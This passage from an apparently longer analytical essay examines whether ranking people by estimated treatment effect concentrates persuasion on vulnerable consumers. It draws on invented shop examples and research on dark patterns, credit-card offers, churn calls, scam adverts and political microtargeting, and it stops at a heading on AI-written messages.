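τ ≈ (r + v) · p(1 − p).

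An experiment gives estimates of τ and p for a group of people, from which s can be calculated. The experiment doesn't show how s divides into r and v, and a system that ranks people by τ doesn't need that information.

Such a system over-selects people with an exploitable weakness exactly when v is higher, on average, among the people with the largest effects than among everyone. That is close to a restatement of the worry, so it helps to ask when it would be true. Suppose first that everyone starts from the same p, so that ranking by effect is the same as ranking by r + v. If the totals follow a bell curve, and v rises or falls with the total in a straight line, then

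average v on the list − average v overall = k × (average s on the list − average s overall),

k = (Var(v) + Cov(r, v)) / Var(r + v).

If v is unrelated to r and accounts for a fifth of the variation in s, then k is 0.2. A list of people whose average shift is 0.30 above the norm will have an average v 0.06 above the norm. So in this simple case we should expect some over-selection whenever the weakness varies between people, even if nobody selects for it. A high s is evidence of a high v, just as a high exam total is evidence of a high mark on question 3.

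This doesn't always happen. The message may exploit nothing, so v is zero for everyone, or it may exploit everyone equally, which is objectionable but doesn't single anyone out. People with the weakness may also respond much less to the honest part of the message, but k is negative only if Cov(r, v) is below −Var(v), which is a strong requirement.

When people differ in how likely they are to act without the message, targeting by estimated effect may also miss vulnerable people, because they may already be very likely or very unlikely to act. Some will have no money left to spend, and others will be so deep in a habit that they act with or without the message. If a compulsive buyer already has a 95% chance of buying, even a shift of 1 in log-odds adds only about 3 percentage points. That ceiling exists because the outcome is yes or no. There is no such ceiling when a company ranks people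 by how much more they will spend, so the same buyer could be at the top of its list.

### Ten thousand customers

In an invented example, a shop has 10,000 customers and has run an experiment large enough to know the buying rates in four groups.

| Group | People | Buy untreated | Buy treated | Effect | Shift s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 3,000 | 40% | 46% | 6 points | 0.25 |
| Committed | 3,000 | 80% | 82% | 2 points | 0.13 |
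| Uninterested | 3,000 | 2% | 3% | 1 point | 0.42 |
| Compulsive | 1,000 | 30% | 50% | 20 points | 0.85 |

The uninterested customers have a larger shift than the undecided ones, but they start so far from buying that it hardly shows.

The shop has the budget to contact 1,000 people. Propensity targeting picks 1,000 committed customers and gains 20 sales. A random list includes about 100 compulsive buyers and gains 47 sales. Effect targeting picks all 1,000 compulsive buyers and gains 200 sales. For the shop, this is a great success, because it gains ten times as many sales as with propensity targeting for the same budget, and the Qini curve would look excellent.

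A tighter budget makes the concentration worse. With 4,000 contacts, effect targeting would add the 3,000 undecided customers, and compulsive buyers would make up a quarter of the list. If the shop contacted everyone, compulsive buyers would make up a tenth of the list, the same as their share of the population.

The shop could decide to leave compulsive buyers alone. It would then contact 1,000 undecided customers and gain 60 sales, 140 fewer than it would without this restriction. The ranking gives the shop no reason to make that choice. *Action-Centered Causal Bandits for Budget-Constrained Promotion Targeting* (2026), a paper on choosing who gets an offer when money is limited, lists three measures from outside the optimizer among those needed to prevent manipulative targeting: offer restrictions, exposure limits and human review.

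In practice the shop's database has no column for compulsive buying. Suppose the closest proxy is late-night browsing, and the late-night browsers are 500 of the compulsive buyers and 1,000 of the undecided. Their average effect is 10.7 points, still the highest of any group the shop can identify. A list of 1,000 drawn from them contains about 333 compulsive buyers. Poor data reduces the problem here, but compulsive buyers' share of the list is still more than three times their share of the population.

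Suppose instead that 10% of the compulsive buyers buy without the message and 11% buy with it, perhaps because the message is dull or because most of them have hit their credit limits. Their effect is then 1 point, and effect targeting picks 1,000 undecided customers, gains 60 sales and contacts no compulsive buyers. The compulsive buyers may be just as compulsive as before, and a different message could still exploit them, but this one has little effect on them. In this example, they fill the list only if their effect is above 6 points.

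Propensity targeting isn't always a safe alternative. It avoided compulsive buyers in the first version only because they bought less often than committed customers. If they bought 90% of the time without treatment and 91% with it, a propensity model would rank them first, even though an effect model would rank them near the bottom.

In the first version, suppose compulsive buyers respond to the honest content of the message just as undecided customers do, with r = 0.25, and the remaining 0.60 of their shift is v, the exploited part. Without the pressure, the message would raise their buying rate from 30% to about 35.4%. That increase of 5.4 points is just below the 6 points for undecided customers, so compulsive buyers rank first only because of the pressure.

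### When a large effect is good for the person

So far, the outcome we have considered is a sale. The same methods can rank people by how much something helps them, and then we may be glad if the worst-off people rank highest.

Singapore runs a national programme for people with high blood pressure. Patients get a Bluetooth monitor and an app, and measure their blood pressure at home at least once a week. The readings go to a dashboard at their clinic, where staff get alerts about abnormal or missed readings, talk to patients remotely and adjust their medicine. Kou (2026), in *Who Benefits from Telemonitoring?*, asked which patients benefit most. There was no randomized trial, so Kou matched 7,278 patients in the programme with similar patients outside it. Six months later, 74.2% of the participants had their blood pressure under control, compared with 69.0% of the matched patients.

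Kou then fitted five uplift models. On patients held back for testing, the results for the best model were as follows.

| Patients, ranked by predicted effect | Difference in blood-pressure control |
|---|---|
| Top 10% | 19 points (95% interval about 8 to 30) |
| Next 40% | 12 points |
| Next 40% | near zero |
| Bottom 10% | −7 points (interval includes zero) |

The top-ranked patients tended to have higher blood pressure, a more recent diagnosis and fewer prescriptions. The programme made almost no difference for patients with normal readings, but a difference of about 20 points for those at the second of three grades of hypertension. Effect targeting favours people in worse health here, whereas in the student experiment it favoured people who were already fairly likely to file.

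The numbers warrant some caution. Kou calculates that a fairly modest hidden difference between the two groups, such as in motivation, could account for the whole average gain of 5 points. The patients who joined probably did so during a clinic visit, while the comparison patients got a random start date, which could also inflate the result. The top tenth of the test set contained only about 290 patients.

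A shop would use the same technique, and Kou calls a patient with a positive estimated effect "persuadable". But here Y is the patient's blood pressure, which the patient presumably wants under control as much as the clinic does. A large τ(x) therefore means a large benefit to the patient, whereas when Y is a purchase, a large τ(x) may not mean a large benefit to the buyer.

Targeting can raise concerns even when the outcome is good. Patients who have had uncontrolled blood pressure for years and already take many medicines ranked low, but Kou warns that this does not mean they need less care. They may need a different treatment. A benevolent goal also doesn't rule out manipulation. A clinic could frighten patients into joining with exaggerated stories about strokes, and the reminders in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* were designed to trigger loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more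 heavily than equal gains. In those cases v is above zero even though the person gains. People disagree about how bad that is, but it differs from the complaint about compulsive buyers, who are pressed into something that harms them.

Kou also reduced the ranking to a rule a nurse could apply by hand: score the patient's blood pressure from 0 to 4, and add 1 if the diagnosis is new. Among patients whose blood pressure was uncontrolled at the start, a version with one more item, for having 1 to 10 prescriptions, beat all five models. A short rule like this also lets anyone see who is on the list. If a lender's model could be reduced to "add 1 if the customer has just missed a rent payment", the lender would have trouble claiming it didn't know whom it was targeting.

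### What a seller does with the knowledge

The logistic model assumes a fixed message and covers only the choice of who receives it. A seller who has found the responsive people can also change the terms it offers them, and economists have worked out some of the consequences.

Heidhues and Kőszegi (2017), in *Naïveté-Based Discrimination*, start with a bank where some customers overdraw their accounts by $2 more than others at any given fee. These heavy users may value the convenience more, or they may overdraw by mistake, for instance by mistiming their bills, and get no benefit from it. The bank's records look the same either way. Customers who make the mistake are "naive", meaning they don't foresee the charges they will run up.

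Suppose a quarter of the customers are heavy users and the bank has no competitors. The paper's formulas then give the results below, where the fee is per dollar overdrawn. (The amounts are chosen to make the algebra easy. No real bank charges $2 on the dollar.)

| | Heavy users value overdrafts | Heavy users make mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Their overdraft fee if the bank can't identify them | $0.50 | $0.50 |
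| Their overdraft fee if it can | $0 | $2 |
| How the account leaves them if the bank can't identify them | $5 better off | $1 worse off |
| How it leaves them if it can | no better or worse off | $4 worse off |
| Value wasted per customer, before and after | $0.125, then $0 | $0.125, then $0.50 |

If heavy users value overdrafts, a bank that can identify them lets them overdraw for free and charges them $11 for the account, which is what it is worth to them. They no longer get the account for less than its worth to them, but they are no worse off than people without one, and nobody avoids a useful overdraft because of the fee. If heavy users overdraw by mistake, the bank can't collect the money through the account charge, because they don't expect to overdraw much and wouldn't pay extra to be able to. So it raises the overdraft fee to $2. They plan not to overdraw, but they overdraw $2 anyway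 and pay $4.

Competition doesn't fix this, because customers compare banks on the charges they expect to pay, so banks don't compete on the unexpected ones. In the model, the overdraft fee is the same however many banks there are. Competition passes the profits from the fee on to other customers as cheaper accounts, but careful customers lose that subsidy when banks can tell them apart from naive ones. In the perfectly competitive version of the example, identifying the naive customers makes both groups worse off and leaves the banks' profits unchanged.

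The harm isn't universal. Heidhues and Kőszegi give the example of a car dealer who sells pointless extras such as rust-proofing. Shrewd buyers refuse them and naive buyers accept, so the dealer may as well offer them to everyone, and knowing in advance who is naive doesn't change the offer. With mobile phone plans, perfect knowledge of who is naive raises total welfare. Careful customers skip useful calls to avoid charges for going over their allowance. If the company can identify these customers, it drops the charge for them, and they make the calls. But a dollar that moves from a careless customer to the phone company doesn't reduce total welfare, and many people would consider it a loss. Across all their cases, Heidhues and Kőszegi find that sorting customers by naivety never makes some people better off without hurting anyone.

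They describe the direct evidence as consistent with firms doing this but not conclusive. They base much of their case on incentives, because naive customers are more profitable and companies increasingly have the data to find them.

*When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2024) models a platform that chooses which product to show a user, where each product is either good (worth 1) or bad (worth 0). Users learn a product's quality by trying it, because bad products eventually disappoint. But some bad products are "glossy", meaning that they don't disappoint for a while. One of the paper's examples is a mobile game with beautiful graphics and easy early levels. The platform starts out knowing no more than the user does, but once it has enough data on how similar users behaved, it can tell which products are glossy.

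The platform charges whatever the user currently believes the product is worth. Suppose the user thinks a product has a 50% chance of being good, and half of all bad products are glossy. Each day without disappointment makes the user more confident that the product is good. If it is actually a worthless glossy product and the gloss never wears off, the user's belief climbs towards 2/3, and so does the price.

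If a product without gloss turns out to be bad, the user gives up on it and the payments stop. A glossy product is certain to be bad, but it won't disappoint the user while the gloss lasts, so a platform that wants steady payments prefers it. Acemoglu and colleagues call this the manipulation effect. The opposing helpfulness effect arises when gloss wears off quickly. The user would soon be disappointed by a glossy product, so the platform does better by steering them towards something good. They prove that the platform's extra knowledge makes users better off when gloss is short-lived and worse off when it is long-lived, while the platform gains in both cases. When gloss is long-lived and the platform already has plenty of products, adding more makes users even worse off, since it raises the chance that there is a glossy one to offer.

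Long-lived gloss is also hard for a seller to detect from its own measurements. For example, sales counted over two weeks don't show whether a debt will go bad two years later.

The result depends on users not realizing what the platform knows. If they did, they could treat any offer except the product they already rate highest as a trick, and the platform could no longer use its knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues think most people don't understand what platforms can infer. That is plausible, but it is an assumption of the model, and people might become warier with experience.

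Liu, Sockin and Xiong (2023) conclude in *Data Privacy and Algorithmic Inequality* that sharing data with a platform helps it match people with products they want, but also exposes those with poor self-control to predatory lending. An average over all users could therefore look fine even though data sharing harms this group.

### Does responsiveness just mean being open to reasons?

A marketer could object that this treats responding to an advert as a sign that something is wrong with the person, when most people respond because the message offered them something. On this view, ranking by effect finds the people to whom the message was most worth sending, and v is a small nuisance term.

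Fernández-Loría and Loría (2025) describe a version of this pattern in *The Amenability Framework*, although they weren't writing about manipulation. They define amenability as a person's tendency to be influenced by an intervention, and suggest that in advertising it mostly reflects interest in the product. A steep discount won't persuade someone with no interest, and someone who has already decided to buy doesn't need one. The best targets are therefore the most interested people who haven't yet decided to buy.

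In the logistic model, this is the case where s is about the same for everyone and only b varies. For most advertised products, few people buy, so p is small and p(1 − p) is nearly equal to p. Ranking people by interest is therefore nearly the same as ranking them by effect. In advertising data, Fernández-Loría and Loría find that predicting who will buy can rank people by effect better than estimating the effect directly, because the direct estimates are so noisy.

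Two findings support the objection. The Obama campaign's high scorers were more likely to call themselves undecided. For the student reminders, a model that assumed the same shift for everyone did at least as well as the flexible one, even though the reminders were designed to work through loss aversion. So a message can use a psychological tendency without singling out people who are unusually susceptible to it.

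But Fernández-Loría and Loría also report an experiment that points the other way. Bauer and colleagues (2024) worked with a fashion retailer that worded its discounts as losses, telling customers not to lose their discount of up to 70%. The estimated effects correlated with loss aversion, which the researchers inferred from customers' behaviour. The discount was a good reason to buy, but wording it as a loss didn't make it any bigger. If more loss-averse people responded more, the ranking probably depended at least partly on how people react to wording. The evidence is modest because it is a correlation with an inferred trait, we can't tell how much of the effect came from the wording, and loss aversion is so common that having a bit more of it hardly makes someone vulnerable. Still, it is enough to reject the claim that effects reflect *only* openness to reasons.

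Fernández-Loría and Loría treat the various traits that make people responsive as parts of a single thing, amenability. That is sensible for ranking people but unhelpful for identifying the most manipulable, because interest in handbags and panic about missing out both raise the same score. Which trait is more common among the people ranked highest depends on the message and on who receives it.

The objection would be easier to judge if sellers asked people why they bought. According to Zard, though, behavioural advertising rests on the premise that watching consumers reveals what they react to better than surveying them does. This may well be true for predicting sales, but it means that the usual data don't include people's reasons for buying.

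A shop could roughly estimate r and v separately by splitting its customers at random into three groups and sending the first nothing, the second a plain offer, and the third the same offer with a resetting countdown clock. The plain offer's effect roughly measures r, and the clock's additional effect roughly measures v. In the earlier example, the plain offer would move compulsive buyers from 30% to about 35%, and the clock would take them to 50%. If the clock added nothing for undecided customers, it would be hard to argue that the compulsive buyers were simply more open to reasons. A site that tests a clock against a plain page before launching it already has most of what it needs for this comparison.

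Heidhues and Kőszegi suggest another kind of test, of whether people can predict their own behavior. Customers' reaction to a fee change before they sign up shows how much they expect to use the service, and their reaction to a surprise change afterwards shows how they actually behave. A large gap suggests that customers are making a mistake, since a customer who knowingly values overdrafts should react the same way both times. Neither test is perfect, because a plain offer of free casino chips can exploit an addiction without any clock. But both would give some evidence about how an influence works, which a treatment effect alone does not.

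## Which consumers respond most to commercial pressure

The worry about effect targeting combines three claims: vulnerable people respond more than others to commercial pressure, firms direct pressure at them, and firms do so because they estimate treatment effects. Each claim needs different evidence. A randomized experiment can show which groups a tactic moves most. Finding out whom firms use it on takes other evidence, such as a record of which households get which letters, but that record doesn't show whether the letters work or how the firms chose the households. The third claim requires evidence that firms would have contacted different people if they had chosen them some other way.

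Most of the research measures education, income, age or financial knowledge, which are loose proxies for vulnerability. Many people with little schooling are hard to fool, and a highly educated person can become vulnerable during a divorce.

### Pre-ticked boxes

A default is what a person gets by doing nothing, such as the travel insurance added to a flight unless the buyer unticks a box. Pre-ticking the box costs the seller nothing and gives the buyer no new facts about the insurance, although some buyers may take it as a recommendation.

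Mrkva, Posner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Nudges Reduce Disparities?*, asked 825 people to make five imaginary financial decisions, each with one answer that would save the most money. In one, someone who only ever pays the minimum on a credit card chooses between three cards, and the right answer is the card with the lowest interest rate. For each decision, the researchers randomly preselected the right answer, a wrong answer or nothing, and participants could change the selection. Participants got 78% of answers right when the right answer was preselected, 71% when nothing was and 62% when a wrong answer was.

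The defaults had about 2.2 times as much effect on the half of the sample with lower socioeconomic status, measured by education, occupation and income, as on the upper half. If that ratio holds in percentage points, the average 16-point swing between bad and good defaults would be about 10 points for the upper half and 22 for the lower. People with weaker arithmetic or less financial knowledge also responded more, and once the researchers accounted for both, socioeconomic status made almost no difference. Defaults seem to work best on people who aren't sure of the answer.

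Participants didn't anticipate this. They guessed that they would be right 65% of the time with a good default and 64% with a bad one, and those with weaker arithmetic skills didn't expect the default to affect them more.

The experiment probably overstates the contrast between groups, because its sample deliberately included extra people with very little or very much education, and nobody lost money by choosing badly. But Mrkva and colleagues found the same pattern with other ways of arranging options, and among workers whose employers had enrolled them in a retirement plan by default.

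A seller who ranked customers by their response to a pre-ticked box would therefore put people with weak arithmetic near the top. Whether being targeted hurts them depends on what they get if they leave the box ticked. Good defaults narrowed the gap between high- and low-status participants, but bad defaults harmed low-status consumers most.

### Dark patterns

Dark patterns are website designs that trick people into a choice or wear them down until they make it. *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021) tested them with an offer of identity-theft protection. Aggressive dark patterns made people about four times as likely to subscribe, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*. Less-educated participants were more susceptible, but only to the milder versions. This may be because mild dark patterns catch people who misread them, while aggressive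 ones also wear down people who understand them.

Zac, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Dark patterns and consumer vulnerability*, expected to find similar differences between groups but mostly didn't. They recruited 2,500 people in the UK to review the website of BeanStocks, a fictitious investment service. A pop-up then offered participants the chance to invest at least £10. Some saw a neutral offer, with a green button to accept and a red one to reject, while others saw a dark pattern. Everyone who accepted went to the same payment page, and the researchers revealed the deception before taking any money.

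| Version of the offer | Clicked to accept | Chose an amount to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 48.8% | 7.9% |
| Reject button in pale grey | 70.5% | 15.1% |
| Two screens with no reject button | 61.3% | 9.6% |
| Wording that shames people who decline | 55.4% | 11.3% |

The grey button raised acceptance by 22 points, a large effect for a change of colour. Most people backed out at the payment page, but the grey button still nearly doubled the share who chose an amount. The screens with no reject button lost most of their effect there, and what remained could be due to chance.

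Zac and colleagues found that the dark patterns worked on people of all incomes, ages and levels of education, with only weak evidence that any of these made much difference. They conclude that the law should protect everyone from dark patterns, as the EU's Digital Services Act does, not just groups considered vulnerable.

This is good evidence against a very large difference between groups, but it doesn't rule out a substantial one. Across the three dark patterns, the average effect on accepting was 13.9 points, with a standard error of 2.7. Splitting a sample in half and comparing the effects in the two halves doubles the standard error, here to about 5.4 points. If the effect were 2.2 times as large among poorer participants, as it was for defaults, the two effects would be about 19 and 9 points, and an experiment of this size would fail to detect the gap about half the time. At the payment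 stage, where the effects were smaller, it would fail more than four times in five. Despite randomization, the group that saw the shaming message also had a different spread of incomes from the group that saw the neutral offer, which makes comparisons by income less reliable.

Even if dark patterns work equally well on rich and poor people, some individuals may be much easier to influence than others. Zac and colleagues cite research by Stango and Zinman, who tested Americans for 17 decision-making biases and found that the median person had 10. The biases varied more among the most educated people than between the most and least educated. A law that protects people by age or income would miss most of that variation, but a system that ranks people by what they recently clicked on might detect some of it.

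### Sales that need an action and sales that don't

The two dark-pattern experiments differed in what happened to people who did nothing. In the identity-theft experiment, as Zac and colleagues describe it, participants read that the site had already signed them up and that monthly bills would start after six free months unless they opted out. The BeanStocks participants had to accept the offer, go to a payment page and pick an amount.

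Whether a tactic relies on action or inaction may explain part of the disagreement over which consumers respond most. A company that makes money when people do nothing catches those who don't understand the offer or aren't paying attention, but a company that needs people to act may lose those same people because they are distracted or have no money. Defaults, the clearest example of a tactic that relies on inaction, produced the clearest difference between groups.

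Some scholars expect poorer people to respond less in general. Roberts's *Nudge-Proof*, as Mrkva and colleagues summarize it, argues that poor people often can't change their behaviour when nudged, because their circumstances leave them too little freedom. For example, a reminder to save doesn't help someone who has no money left to save. Research on scarcity suggests that people who are short of money concentrate on the decision in front of them and neglect others. That could make them harder to nudge on the urgent decision and also lead them to ignore adverts about anything else.

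Mrkva and colleagues' results count against this view for defaults, but the view fits the student-aid experiment, in which students who had dropped out responded less to reminders than those still enrolled. The BeanStocks data are at most weak evidence. Participants with higher incomes were slightly more likely to choose an amount to pay, but the difference could be due to chance. It is also a difference in who paid, which doesn't establish whom the dark patterns influenced.

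Zac and colleagues point out that dark patterns are most effective when a site already stores the customer's payment details, so that one click completes the purchase. A payment page gives people time to reconsider, and people short of money would have to face the cost there. Without that page, a lack of money is less likely to stop them from buying.

None of these experiments was designed to recruit people who were addicted, in debt or in distress. We therefore can't learn from them how a free-bet offer affects someone with a gambling problem, the sort of case that most worries critics of targeting.

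### What card companies send to less-educated households

Experiments on volunteers don't show what firms do with their customers. Ru and Schoar (2020), in *Do credit card companies screen for behavioural biases?*, looked at more than 1.3 million credit-card offers that American households received between 1999 and 2016. They used software to record the fees and interest rates in each letter, where on the page each one appeared, the size of the type and how complicated the language was.

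Many of the offers combined a low introductory rate with high charges later. The low rate nearly always appeared on the front of the letter, in large type. Over 90% of the letters listed late fees, penalty interest rates or over-limit fees only on the back pages, usually in small type.

Less-educated households got more offers of this kind than better-educated households with similar incomes, credit scores and ages, even from the same bank. Compared with people who hadn't finished high school, people with graduate degrees got offers with late fees 2% lower, over-limit fees 4% lower and annual fees about 12% higher, and were 11% less likely to get a low introductory rate. Letters to less-educated households used simpler language on the front and more complicated language on the back. These households were also more likely to get an offer that was worse in every respect than another offer from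 the same bank at the same time.

The differences in fees are small, since 2% of a $35 late fee is 70 cents. The layout of the letters is more revealing because it helps rule out the possibility that banks are simply offering later charges to people who are short of cash and might reasonably prefer them. A bank doing that would have no reason to put the later charges in small type. That explanation also fits poorly with the finding that, among equally educated households, the wealthier ones got the higher late fees.

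Banks also risk losing money when they mislead customers, because a customer who doesn't understand what a card costs may be unable to pay the bill. Ru and Schoar tested this by looking at states that made unemployment benefits more generous, which lowered the risk that a borrower who lost a job would default. The share of offers with low introductory rates rose by 18.9%, late fees rose by 2.7%, and more of the unattractive terms moved to the back pages. The changes were larger for less-educated households. A lender that counts repayments rather than only sign-ups will avoid some of the people it could most easily mislead.

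This is strong evidence that firms direct hidden charges at people they expect to overlook them. It is tailoring in the sense used earlier, since the bank may write to everyone and vary the letter. The evidence doesn't show that less-educated people respond more, because the data cover the letters banks sent and not the cards people took out. Other research that Ru and Schoar cite comes closer to that question. People who took up inferior card offers had poorer credit to begin with and defaulted more often later. Cardholders in another dataset paid about $14 a month in fees on average, but these fees fell by about 75% over four years as the cardholders learned to avoid them. Susceptibility to such charges may therefore be partly due to inexperience rather than a fixed trait.

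The letters also don't show how the banks decided what to send. A bank could have produced this pattern by running randomized mailings and estimating their effects, by predicting who runs up fees, or by relying on a marketer's guess about what would work.

### Customers a company would rather not contact

In all these cases, the harm comes from something a company sends or shows people. A company can also profit by leaving people alone.

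In the phone-plan experiment described earlier, a call about switching plans raised departures over the next three months from 6.4% to 10.0%. Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher ran the experiment, reported in *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations*, with 64,147 customers of a South American phone company. Most paid a fixed fee of just under $40 a month for call credit plus a bonus, and when that ran out they bought more credit without a bonus. On average they spent over $110 a month. The company recommended plans with a higher fixed fee, of $47 or $63. For each customer, at least one of these plans would have cost less overall in each of the previous three months.

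A higher fee can save a customer money. Suppose the bonus is a third and a customer uses $120 of credit a month. On the $39 plan, the customer starts with $52 of credit and buys another $68, paying $107 in total. On the $63 plan, the customer starts with $84, buys another $36 and pays $99.

Only 828 of the 54,089 customers the company contacted took up the offer. The rest were more likely than the control group to switch plans later on their own, without the offer's $15 monthly credit, and more likely to leave the company. Ascarza and colleagues suggest that the calls overcame customers' inertia and drew their attention to how much they were spending. Contact alone doesn't seem to be enough to drive customers away. When the company texted a different set of customers about a discounted handset, departures did not change significantly.

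The effect varied a lot with how customers had used their phones. The table compares four groups of about 2,565 people each.

| Past phone use | Left without advice | Left with advice | Change in revenue per customer over three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, a little over the plan's credit | 8.8% | 8.1% | +$7 |
| Steady, far over | 7.5% | 9.3% | −$11 |
| Variable, a little over | 7.3% | 15.0% | −$6 |
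| Variable, far over | 6.8% | 14.3% | −$42 |

A company that targeted by effect would advise at most the customers in the top row, and even their $7 could be due to chance. It would certainly not advise those in the bottom row, since advising them all would have cost about $107,000 in three months. Yet the customers in the bottom row were also all on poor plans, and were among those who went furthest over their credit. To exclude them, the model needs only data showing that revenue falls when someone calls them, not a measure of their inattention.

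These customers are do-not-disturbs, at least on average, so they rank at the bottom of the list. Someone who checked the company's contact list for vulnerable people would find nothing wrong, because the people losing money aren't on it.

Ascarza and colleagues calculated what a targeted campaign would have achieved but don't say the company ran one. They also couldn't see where departing customers went, so we don't know how many found a better deal. Still, the incentive is clear, even if no one at the company wants customers to overpay.

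### Who sees the scam adverts

Horwitz (2025), in stories collected as *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, described internal Meta documents about fraud on the company's platforms. According to one document from December 2024, Meta showed users an estimated 15 billion adverts a day that bore clear signs of being scams. According to another, it earned about $7 billion a year from these adverts. Meta banned advertisers only when its systems put the probability of fraud at 95% or more. It charged other suspected scammers more, hoping to deter them.

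The documents also note that people who click on scam adverts are likely to see more of them, because Meta's system is designed to match adverts to users' interests.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the documents "present a selective view". Meta had internally estimated that scams and other banned adverts brought in 10.1% of its 2024 revenue. Stone called this estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said the true figure was lower, but declined to give it. He also said that user reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58% in 18 months. Meta put fraud at less than 10% of revenue in a statement quoted in Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem*. Stone didn't address what happens to people who click on the adverts in his published replies.

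Horwitz describes personalization by interest, which learns from clicks. He doesn't report that Meta estimated the treatment effects of scam adverts, so on this evidence Meta was using a form of propensity targeting.

For scams, though, targeting the people most likely to respond selects nearly the same people as targeting those with the largest estimated effect. Hardly anyone sends money to a fake investment scheme they have never heard of, so the chance that a person falls for the advert almost equals the advert's effect on that person. For clicks, the two are exactly equal, because nobody can click on an advert they haven't seen.

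It is less certain that the people who click are vulnerable. Horwitz doesn't report their ages, finances or losses, and some may only be curious. But a person who has clicked on one fake investment advert is probably more likely than average to fall for the next. Meta's system can therefore concentrate scams on susceptible people even if nobody designed it to and it doesn't distinguish scams from other adverts.

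### Would another method have chosen different people?

The scam adverts and the experiment on defaults both suggest that a firm can concentrate pressure on responsive people without estimating any effects. In the experiment, lower-status participants chose worse options more often even with nothing preselected. A seller who only predicted who would end up with the worse option would therefore have put them at the top of the list, as would a seller using an effect model.

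Effect estimation matters more when people's response to a treatment isn't obvious from their usual behavior. The phone company's managers had hoped that advice would *reduce* departures. Without a control group, they couldn't have known how many customers left because of the calls, and they might have kept giving customers useful advice. This is the best evidence that effect estimation itself can cause harm, and the harm comes from withholding help, not from applying pressure.

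There is less evidence about pressure from firms. The closest case is the fashion retailer's experiment with discounts worded as losses, but loss-averse shoppers are a very different group from people in trouble.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Zac and colleagues gave participants a questionnaire about impulse buying, trust and financial knowledge before randomly choosing which offer each would see. With a much larger sample, researchers could rank the same people once by how likely they were to buy and once by estimated effect, then count the impulsive buyers in the top tenth of each list. Large online retailers already run experiments on enough people to do this, but their sales records don't usually include questionnaire answers about impulse buying.

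## What political microtargeting achieves

Fear of political microtargeting grew after 2016, when the consultancy Cambridge Analytica became notorious for using Facebook data in election campaigns. Its chief executive, Alexander Nix, had boasted that it swayed voters by exploiting their psychological vulnerabilities. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) say this claim was probably exaggerated. Researchers have since tested whether targeting changes more minds, although Druckman (2023), in *Persuasive Political Targeting*, called such research relatively scarce. They have hardly tested whether it works by exploiting psychological vulnerabilities, so evidence that targeting works would support only the part of Nix's claim about swaying voters.

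### Matching the message to the voter

Tailoring helps only if different people need different adverts. Write τₖ(x), as before, for the effect of message k on people with characteristics x. The gain from tailoring over the best single message is then

E[maxₖ τₖ(X)] − maxₖ E[τₖ(X)].

The left-hand term is the average effect when each person gets the message that works best on people like them, and the right-hand term is the average effect when everyone gets the one message with the highest average effect.

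Suppose half the voters are Democrats and half are Republicans. Advert A raises support for a policy by 6 points among Democrats and 2 among Republicans, and advert B raises it by 3 among Democrats and 4 among Republicans. Showing everyone A raises overall support by 4 points, showing everyone B raises it by 3.5, and showing A to Democrats and B to Republicans raises it by 5. But if B raised support among Republicans by only 1 point, A would be the better advert for both parties and tailoring would gain nothing, even though Democrats respond to A three times as strongly as Republicans do.

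Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) measured this gain in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, using a method described in MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. Over 23,000 people first saw either basic information about a policy or one of many video adverts about it. The two policies were the US Citizenship Act of 2021, an immigration bill, and universal basic income. A machine-learning model learned from the responses which advert worked best on which kind of person. The researchers then recruited over 5,000 more people and randomly gave them the basic information, the advert that worked best on average, an advert picked at random, or the advert the model picked for them.

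Selecting adverts using one characteristic of each person, such as party, was about 70% more effective than using the best single advert. Using up to four characteristics, such as age, ideology and moral values, added nothing. The 70% is relative to a small effect, so if the best single advert raised support by 3 points, tailoring would raise it by about 5. The advantage varied substantially between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment that simulated a less common kind of campaign. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that targeting is often a good idea but "clearly not mind control".

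A campaign can't learn about someone's debts, health or marriage from their party alone. If party supplies nearly all the benefit of tailoring, the tailored adverts probably work by raising points that a party's supporters already care about. That is some evidence against Nix's picture, but the data didn't record private weaknesses, so the model couldn't have detected them.

A smaller experiment reported a much larger effect in one subgroup. Jacobs-Harukawa (2021), in *Does Microtargeting Work?*, showed each person one of five anti-Biden adverts six days before the 2020 election. The first 1,500 people saw one at random, and a model trained on their answers chose the adverts for the next 900. Tailoring made no significant difference on average, or among Democrats or Republicans. Among unaligned people who hadn't yet voted, tailoring raised dislike of Biden by 8.7 points and cut the share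 intending to vote for him by 7.1 points.

Those figures come from swapping one anti-Biden advert for another. Other experiments have found that showing people a presidential advert typically moves votes by less than a percentage point, so a 7-point gain from choosing a better one is hard to believe. The unaligned group had only 586 people, and the study compared people who took the survey earlier with people who took it later, rather than randomly assigned groups. The result for voting intention was no longer significant with a different statistical model.

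### Matching the message to a personality

Tailoring by personality comes closer to what Nix described. Simchon and colleagues studied openness to experience, the tendency to seek novelty rather than prefer the familiar. They used a language model to score how well ten real political adverts from Facebook would suit open people, then asked participants in the UK to rate how persuasive the adverts were. People gave higher ratings to adverts that matched their personality, and each extra standard deviation of mismatch lowered the rating by 0.07 to 0.08 points on a five-point scale. The researchers then had AI models rewrite adverts for people high or low in openness. The effect of a mismatch was 0.03 points with ChatGPT and 0.01 with the older GPT-3, though the GPT-3 result could have been chance.

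Simchon and colleagues calculate that replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match would move about 2,500 people in every 100,000 past the midpoint of the rating scale. They count these people as persuaded, although participants only rated how persuasive an advert seemed, and nobody measured whether they changed their minds. In earlier research that the paper cites, such ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with attitudes or intentions, and so accounted for about 17% of the variation.

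No one has shown that people high in openness, who like new ideas, are easier to exploit than people who like tradition. An advert that matches someone's personality could still work without them noticing why, and Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) found in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* that pop-up warnings didn't remove the benefit of matching. But getting a small gain by matching an advert's style to a person's taste is very different from finding each person's vulnerabilities.

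### Messages written by AI for one person

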